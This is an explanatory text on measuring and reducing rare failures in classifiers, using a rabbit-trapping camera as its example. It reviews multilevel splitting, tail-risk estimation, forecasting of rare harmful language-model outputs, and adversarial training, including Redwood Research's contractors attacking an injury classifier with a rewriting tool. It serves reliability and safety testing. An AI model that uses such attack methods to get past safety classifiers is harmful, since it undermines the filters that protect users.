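A classifier has one advantage over the standing agent. A body either falls or doesn't, but a classifier's scores show how close it came to an error. Multilevel splitting uses this to turn one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The probability of the rare event is the product of the probabilities along the chain. For the simplified classifier with the 100-value code, it works like this:

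1. Generate 10,000 random pictures and compute each one's margin, the score for "rabbit" minus that for "squirrel".
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy these 1,000 pictures until there are 10,000 again.
4. Make many small random changes to the code of each copy and undo any change that takes the margin back above the level. A further rule keeps common codes more common than unusual ones.
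5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

| Stage | Margin below | Share of the previous stage | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 29% | 1 in 3.5 million |

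Each extra stage lets the method estimate the frequency of an event ten times rarer, and takes about as much work as the stage before. The method is therefore most useful for extremely rare failures. For moderately rare ones, the many small changes in step 4 can add back much of the work the method saves.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted splitting, a technique from 1951, to neural networks. The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 requirements that it might violate. Exact methods had already shown that the network violated 172 of them. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Random sampling with 10 billion samples took about three minutes per requirement and missed the eight rarest violations.

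They then tested image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters that sorted small photos into 100 classes. For that one, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with an hour for random sampling, and the two methods agreed where random sampling could measure the rate. The inputs were again made by altering pixels, this time with random changes of limited size to a single test photo. Each estimate is therefore the share of slightly altered copies of one photo that the classifier gets wrong, not how often it will get a new photo wrong. Applying splitting to a generator's codes would come closer to what the camera's developers want, but every picture would have to keep showing a rabbit as its code changed.

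Small random changes may also miss some failures. Webb and colleagues needed more of these changes for larger images, and their estimates became biased when they kept too large a share of the samples at each stage. If the grass-behind-the-back failure lies far from the pictures kept in the early stages, splitting can miss it and give an estimate that is too low.

### Estimating a rate without a failing image

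All of these methods require at least one observed failure to give a rate above zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the rate without one. The center studies risks from advanced AI, and its main concern is a system that behaves well in every test but would very occasionally do something disastrous.

This method uses the network's internal values to estimate how likely a failure is. In the center's example, a disaster requires 20 of these values to be too large at the same time. If each is too large for one input in 100, and they vary independently, the probability of a disaster is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This is easy to calculate, even though no search would find such an input.

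A general version follows a whole distribution of inputs through the network. It approximates the first layer's activations with a bell curve, then computes the bell curve that best fits the activations of each later layer in turn. The curve at the output gives an estimated probability of the unwanted answer.

Multiplying the frequencies of separate conditions assumes that they are independent, and this assumption is the weak point of the estimate. Suppose a camera's classifier makes the confusion when a rabbit's ears are hidden (one picture in 100), grass rises behind its back (one in 50) and the light is poor (one in 10), all in the same picture. If the conditions are independent, this happens in one picture in 50,000. But if rabbits crouch mostly in long grass at dusk, the true rate could be ten times higher or more.

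The method has had limited success so far, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that the method had not beaten importance sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the methods on three small language models. They estimated how often a model would pick a particular next word or word fragment in response to random text, when that probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true values with more than 4 billion samples but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by extrapolating from internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling.

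*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the text. Searches through text often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while the method that assumed independence mostly overestimated it. Splitting often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but the method that overestimates could do best when underestimates were penalized much more. The second kind of scoring seems more appropriate for a camera that must not trap rabbits.

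The Alignment Research Center's later work uses simpler, untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that needs no samples and is much more efficient than random sampling on such networks when they are wide. According to the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method's error is sometimes under 30% even for probabilities 100 times too small for random sampling to estimate with similar computation. This is encouraging, but a trained classifier has learned features that a random network lacks. None of these studies tests a trained image classifier, so the camera's developers cannot yet rely on the approach.

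### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Developers can also look at near misses. The 1,000 rabbit photos in a clean test all have low squirrel scores, but some scores are higher than others. If the highest scores rise steadily as the number of photos grows, the developers may be able to predict how many photos it would take for one to score high enough to cause an error.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for language models. They measured the probability p that each test question would draw out a harmful answer, and converted it to

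ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory predicts that, for the most dangerous questions, ψ rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten for 86% of the misuse cases. In a broader set of tests, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

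For the camera, p could be the score the classifier gives "squirrel" on a rabbit photo. Suppose one photo in 100 scores above 0.01 and one in 1,000 scores above 0.05. A line through these two points reaches 0.5, where the label changes if there are only two classes, at one photo in 2.5 million. If the second score had been 0.06, the line would reach 0.5 at one in 700,000. With so few high scores, a single photo can change the forecast severalfold.

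A more serious problem with the hard case is that the test set contains about one crouching rabbit, though nearly all the failures come from that pose. The line therefore mostly reflects ordinary rabbits, and the developers would forecast one failure in 2.5 million pictures when the true rate is one in 20,000. Jones and colleagues warn that a test set may be too small to capture the extremes, and they assume that it has the same distribution as the questions in use.

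Their experiments cover only language models. Webb and colleagues mention an earlier use of extreme-value theory on neural networks, which estimated the smallest input change that would cause an error. Its estimates were often demonstrably too high, and even an accurate estimate would not give a failure rate.

### When a search finds nothing

If the developers check 1,000 random photos of crouching rabbits and find no failures, the zero-failure bound puts the confusion rate for that pose below 0.3%, or at most 30 failures a year. A directed search that finds no failures gives no such limit, because its images are not randomly sampled from images that occur in use.

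Suppose the developers start a search from each of 1,000 random codes and none leads to a confusion. They can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of starting codes lead this search to a confusion. The search also counts a starting picture that the classifier already confuses, so the same bound applies to the confusion rate among the generator's random pictures. But the developers could have found this second bound by testing the 1,000 starting pictures without searching.

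To conclude more, they need to know how good the search is at finding confusions that exist. If they thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a serious confusion, an empty search should change their minds as follows:

| Chance that the search finds an existing confusion | Chance of a confusion after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The developers can measure how reliably the search finds faults by planting them in copies of the classifier, as Metzen and colleagues did. If the search finds the fault in all of 20 copies, the developers can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of such faults. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, particularly if they affect only one picture in 20 within a narrow subgroup.

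An estimate of zero also needs careful interpretation. Multilevel splitting would run forever on a classifier that never fails, so Webb and colleagues stop it and report zero once the running estimate drops below a chosen threshold (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment). A zero therefore means the rate is probably below the threshold, provided the small random changes could have reached the failures. Importance sampling also returns zero when it finds no failures, but this may only mean that the test missed the images that cause them.

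Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case, a program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular output, even though it is easy to estimate what share of inputs would. A classifier is much easier to search, but its developers still cannot treat a search that finds no confusions as evidence about conditions the search didn't cover.

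## Retraining on the failures found and testing again

The camera's developers now have 300 checked pictures of rabbits that their classifier mistakes for squirrels. They can add these to the training set, labelled "rabbit", and retrain the classifier. The new version will very probably get most of the 300 right, but because a large network can memorise them, this doesn't show that it will trap fewer rabbits. To find out whether it will, the developers have to search the new version for failures. They will usually find some, and then they have to retrain and test again.

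### The loop

1. Search for failures and have people confirm what each picture shows.
2. Set some of the confirmed failures aside for testing. Add the rest to the training set, along with ordinary photos of both classes.
3. Retrain the classifier.
4. Search the new version from new starting points, preferably with a method or a team that took no part in earlier rounds.
5. Repeat until a search of a fixed size finds nothing, then test on images that no earlier step has used.

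Engineers call this adversarial training because the search serves as the adversary. Much of the research on adversarial training concerns pixel noise, but this search can use any picture that people would call a rabbit.

The search in step 4 can't cover every possible picture, because even tiny pictures have far too many possible versions. If it could, each round would either find a rabbit that the classifier gets wrong or prove that none exists. The loop would then eventually end with a classifier that never makes the confusion, provided that the classifier learns from its mistakes and that some setting of its internal numbers avoids them all. In practice, developers use a search program or a team of people, and stop after enough failed searches in a row. The finished classifier is then only known to withstand that program or team.

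After each round, the developers also have to check how many squirrels the classifier still recognises, because a search for rabbits labelled as squirrels would find no errors in a classifier that labels everything "rabbit".

The main objection is that the developers have to find every kind of failure that matters, because missing just one is enough to trap a rabbit. Suppose the first kind takes an hour to find and each further kind takes twice as long as the one before. Ten kinds then take 1,023 hours, about six weeks of continuous computing, and the fifteenth alone takes nearly two years. Meanwhile, the cameras take 10 million pictures of rabbits a year, any of which could trigger a kind of failure the developers have not found.

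This is less serious for a garden camera than for a system under attack, because nobody is searching for the classifier's weak points. A kind of failure that turns up once in a billion pictures can stay undiscovered without much harm, and correcting one kind may also correct similar ones. But neither point gives the developers a guarantee that no failures remain. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about language models, saying that testers who play the attacker can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there isn't one.

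### A trial with stories

The closest thing to a full trial of this loop used text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took a language model that reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A separate classifier was meant to block any sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character, and the researchers chose to treat any injury it let through as a catastrophe.

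The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled passages and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got a low injury score, which gave 1,492 training examples. The language model GPT-3 reworded these to make another 12,514. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 more by rewriting passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Contractors labelled all the passages, including the ones GPT-3 reworded. The researchers removed one ordinary passage from the training set for every new one, so that any improvement could not be due to more data.

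Ziegler and colleagues then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Classifier | Minutes per failure without the tool | Minutes per failure with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three attacks | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time in both columns. The tool saved between a third and two fifths of that time. An earlier draft of the paper reported a tenfold gain from the tool, but that figure came from an informal test with one contractor.

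Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. The researchers collected 100,033 new ones, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two of these. In the earlier draft, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 0.003% of the sentences that got past the baseline classifier would contain an injury, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.007%. The estimate for the final classifier was 0.002%, with an interval nearly as wide. Both of the final classifier's misses were doubtful cases. In one, a character tells another that he didn't look so good last time, which could mean that he had been hurt or drunk.

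The low failure rate came mostly from the threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the stories, because the language model could write another sentence. People who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred those filtered by the final classifier 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

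### Whether a doubling is much

Ten contractors each using the tool for eight hours would find about 370 failures in the baseline classifier and about 185 in the final one. This is a small gain for anyone who had hoped for a classifier that people can't break. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for many more nines of reliability (99.99% has four), and he thought other kinds of attack would probably still work.

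Repeated doublings would make the method effective, since ten of them would raise 13 minutes to about 220 hours. But nothing in the experiment suggests that each round would bring another doubling, and the first is likely to be the easiest. The classifier was also small by the standards of language models, with 304 million parameters, and a few thousand rewritten passages may be too few to teach it much. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to do substantially better, but thought it would still leave them in qualitatively the same situation.

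Some of the gain may be less useful than it looks, because contractors who work with the same tool tend to produce similar passages, and a classifier can learn to flag those without getting better at recognising injuries. Some evidence counts against the worst version of this worry. The final classifier caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones, and the passages that fooled it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. So retraining had created few new failures, and most of those that remained were old ones the attacks had not found.

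The failures also seemed to become milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten passages per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and rated those that fooled later classifiers as less severe. This is weak evidence with so few passages and only one rater, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found worse failures than the contractors had, with direct descriptions of injuries.

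The camera's developers can't assume that the factor of two applies to their own classifier. Much of the difficulty with the stories came from the unclear boundary of what counts as injury. Contractors had to lower the score while keeping the passage injurious, so they increasingly used hints and figures of speech. A rabbit in clear view is easier to judge, and judges can discard any picture they have doubts about. The tool doesn't transfer directly either, because it replaces one word at a time, and changing one pixel seldom produces a different scene. Searching through an image generator's codes does a similar job, but it mostly takes computing time, so contractor minutes are a poor measure of the effort involved.

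### Repairing an image classifier

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) ran a loop like this on images in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, and engineers use the name for classifiers that rely on a shortcut.

One method uses a diffusion model to turn training images into counterfactuals, altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. A "teacher", either a person or a program, compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed. If a classifier for blond hair changes its answer because the diffusion model added or removed make-up, the hair is still the same colour, so the new image goes into the training set with its original label. The classifier is then retrained, and the next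 round starts from the retrained version.

Bender and colleagues choose the best version by generating new altered images and counting how many of the changes the teacher accepts as genuine. They don't use accuracy on held-out photos, because those photos may contain the same shortcut.

The table shows how well this worked. Each score is the average of four accuracies, one for each class with and without the misleading cue, so a classifier that relies entirely on the cue scores about 50%. The next-to-last column gives the best of five other methods.

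| What the classifier should recognise | Misleading cue | Before | Best other method | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex of the person | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells | Hospital that made the slide | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

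The follicle images are most like the camera's problem. They come from rat ovaries, and a follicle counts as growing if it has extra layers of a certain kind of cell. Growing follicles are usually larger, so a classifier can do fairly well by size alone. Of the 1,507 images, only 117 showed a small growing follicle and only 155 showed a large follicle at the earlier stage. The method does not require anyone to identify size as the problem in advance, whereas the other methods in the table that rely on subgroup labels were given perfect ones. In tests on the squares and the smiles, it worked even when the training set had no examples that went against the cue. Reweighting cannot work in that case because there are no such examples to give more weight.

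Most of these results depend on a teacher network trained on data without the shortcut. A developer would not normally have such a network, and one who did could use it as the product. Bender and colleagues also tried a human teacher, but only on the squares, where the repair worked almost as well. A teacher that accepted and rejected images at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so careless labelling of the 300 rabbits could do more harm than leaving them out.

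The program that alters the images matters just as much. With three alternatives to the one Bender and colleagues chose, the score on cancer cells stayed at 55.3% or fell. These classifiers also had large, systematic faults. Raising a score from 66% to 84% is a real improvement, but the camera's developers cannot infer from it whether an error rate of one in 20 on a rare pose would fall to one in 20,000 or only to one in 40.

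### Side effects

Retraining can fix some errors but cause others on different images. The repairs by Slack and colleagues made two of their three classifiers slightly worse on the ordinary test set, and the new network that Paterson and colleagues trained made a few new errors on unusual cats.

Suppose the camera's developers add several thousand generated pictures of crouching rabbits, and the confusion rate for that pose falls from 5% to 0.5%, or from 500 failures a year to 50. But the classifier now associates a low, rounded back with rabbits and is less confident about rabbits stretched out in mid-hop. If a tenth of all rabbit pictures show hopping rabbits, and one in 1,000 of these now gets the label "squirrel", that adds 1,000 failures a year. The camera then traps about twice as many rabbits, even though a test on crouching rabbits shows a tenfold improvement. A standard test with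 1,000 random photos would most likely miss the new failures too.

The developers should therefore repeat the grid test from before the repair with newly generated images in every cell, paying particular attention to cells that differ from the repaired one in a single attribute. They should also test crouching squirrels. If the classifier now calls those rabbits, the mistake does little harm, but it shows that the classifier relies on the pose rather than the animal.

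### Keeping the test apart from the repair

An image that the classifier has trained on is no longer a reliable test, because the classifier may have memorised it. Near copies have the same problem. If ten pictures come from one burst, or from one prompt with slightly different codes, and nine go into training, the tenth is hardly new to the classifier. Before training, the developers need to assign each garden, burst and group of similar codes entirely to either training or testing.

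The classifier can also learn from traces that the generator leaves in its images. If the developers add 5,000 generated rabbits and no generated squirrels, it can learn that anything that looks generated is a rabbit. It will then pass every test made with that generator while doing no better in gardens. Adding the same number of generated squirrels, in the same scenes, removes this shortcut.

To see how far the repair extends, the developers can keep some kinds of ground out of the training images, and use a second generator only for testing. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

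| 1,000 new pictures of crouching rabbits | Failures before the repair | Failures after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator, same prompts | 50 | 2 |
| Same generator, kinds of ground kept out of training | 50 | 12 |
| Another generator | 50 | 20 |
| Photos from gardens kept out of training | 50 | 30 |

Based on the top row, the developers would expect failures from this pose to drop from 500 a year to 20. Based on the photos, they would expect 300, with a 95% interval from about 200 to 430. The rows in between help explain the difference, because they show that part of what the classifier learned applies only to the kinds of ground it saw, and part only to one generator's pictures.

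A test also becomes less reliable if the developers use it to choose between versions, for the same reason that the worst of many subgroups looks worse than it is. If 20 retrained versions all still fail on 5% of crouching rabbits, and each is tested on its own 100 photos, there is about an even chance that the best one will show no more than one failure. The developers should therefore measure the chosen version again on new images. The researchers at Redwood took similar precautions with people. They assigned each contractor a classifier at random every day, without telling them which one, and had others label the results.

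### A threshold for the costly label

Retraining works on known failures and ones that resemble them. A stricter threshold can also stop unknown failures if their scores fall below it. Only the label "squirrel" needs a stricter threshold, because no other label springs the trap.

Suppose the cameras take 10 million pictures of squirrels a year as well as 10 million of rabbits, and that each picture is of a different animal. A spared squirrel again counts as a loss of 1 and a trapped rabbit as a loss of 10,000. The developers measure, before any retraining, how many animals score above each threshold:

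| Squirrel score needed | Rabbits trapped a year | Squirrels spared | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 510 | 2% | 5.3 million |
| 0.9 | 204 | 5% | 2.5 million |
| 0.99 | 51 | 15% | 2.0 million |
| 0.999 | 20 | 40% | 4.2 million |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 70% | 7.1 million |

The loss is lowest at a threshold of 0.99. If the scores were true probabilities, the best threshold would be 0.9999, but here that choice more than triples the loss. The cameras record 2.5 million squirrels and only 31 rabbits with scores between 0.99 and 0.999, so an animal in this range is far more certain to be a squirrel than its score suggests. The developers therefore have to set the threshold from measured results.

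An owner who refuses to trade rabbits for squirrels would instead set a limit on rabbits. A limit of 25 a year across all the cameras requires a threshold of 0.999, which lets two squirrels in five escape. No row of the table gets the number of rabbits to zero. The lower rows are also hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one crouching rabbit in 1,000 scores above a threshold takes about 3,000 photos of the pose with none above it.

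The trap stays open whether this camera abstains or answers "rabbit". Abstaining does little harm here, since a squirrel that escapes today may well come back. The same was true for the story writer, which could try another sentence. A car that can't identify what is in front of it has no similarly safe option, because braking hard and driving on can both hurt someone. Any system that may abstain must also answer a minimum share of cases, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

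### A second sensor or a person

A second check helps if it fails on different animals from the first. The developers might add another image classifier and spring the trap only when both label the animal a squirrel. But if the second classifier repeats 78% of the first one's errors, as in the test by Wiles and colleagues, the number of trapped rabbits would fall only from 510 to about 400.

A scale in the floor of the trap doesn't depend on the picture. Most adult rabbits are much heavier than squirrels. If the scale mistakes one rabbit in 100 for a squirrel, and does so independently of the camera, both will misclassify the same rabbit about five times a year. But young rabbits can weigh as little as a squirrel, and they may also be the ones that crouch most. If a fifth of the rabbits that the camera misclassifies are that light, the scale will miss about 100 of them a year. To learn which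 figure is closer, the developers have to weigh the rabbits that the camera misclassifies, because the scale's error rate on those may differ from its error rate on rabbits in general.

The developers could also send each "squirrel" picture to the owner's phone and wait for a yes. With 100,000 cameras, each owner would get about 100 pictures a year, perhaps five minutes' work, but would see a rabbit only about once in 200 years. People who have always answered yes will probably stop looking closely, much as the operator in Tempe failed to watch the road. The developers could occasionally mix in known pictures of rabbits to measure how many owners still notice. Instead of asking owners to confirm pictures, they could replace the trap with a cage that holds the animal unharmed until someone checks it. The classifier would make as many mistakes as before, but owners could release any rabbits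 they found.
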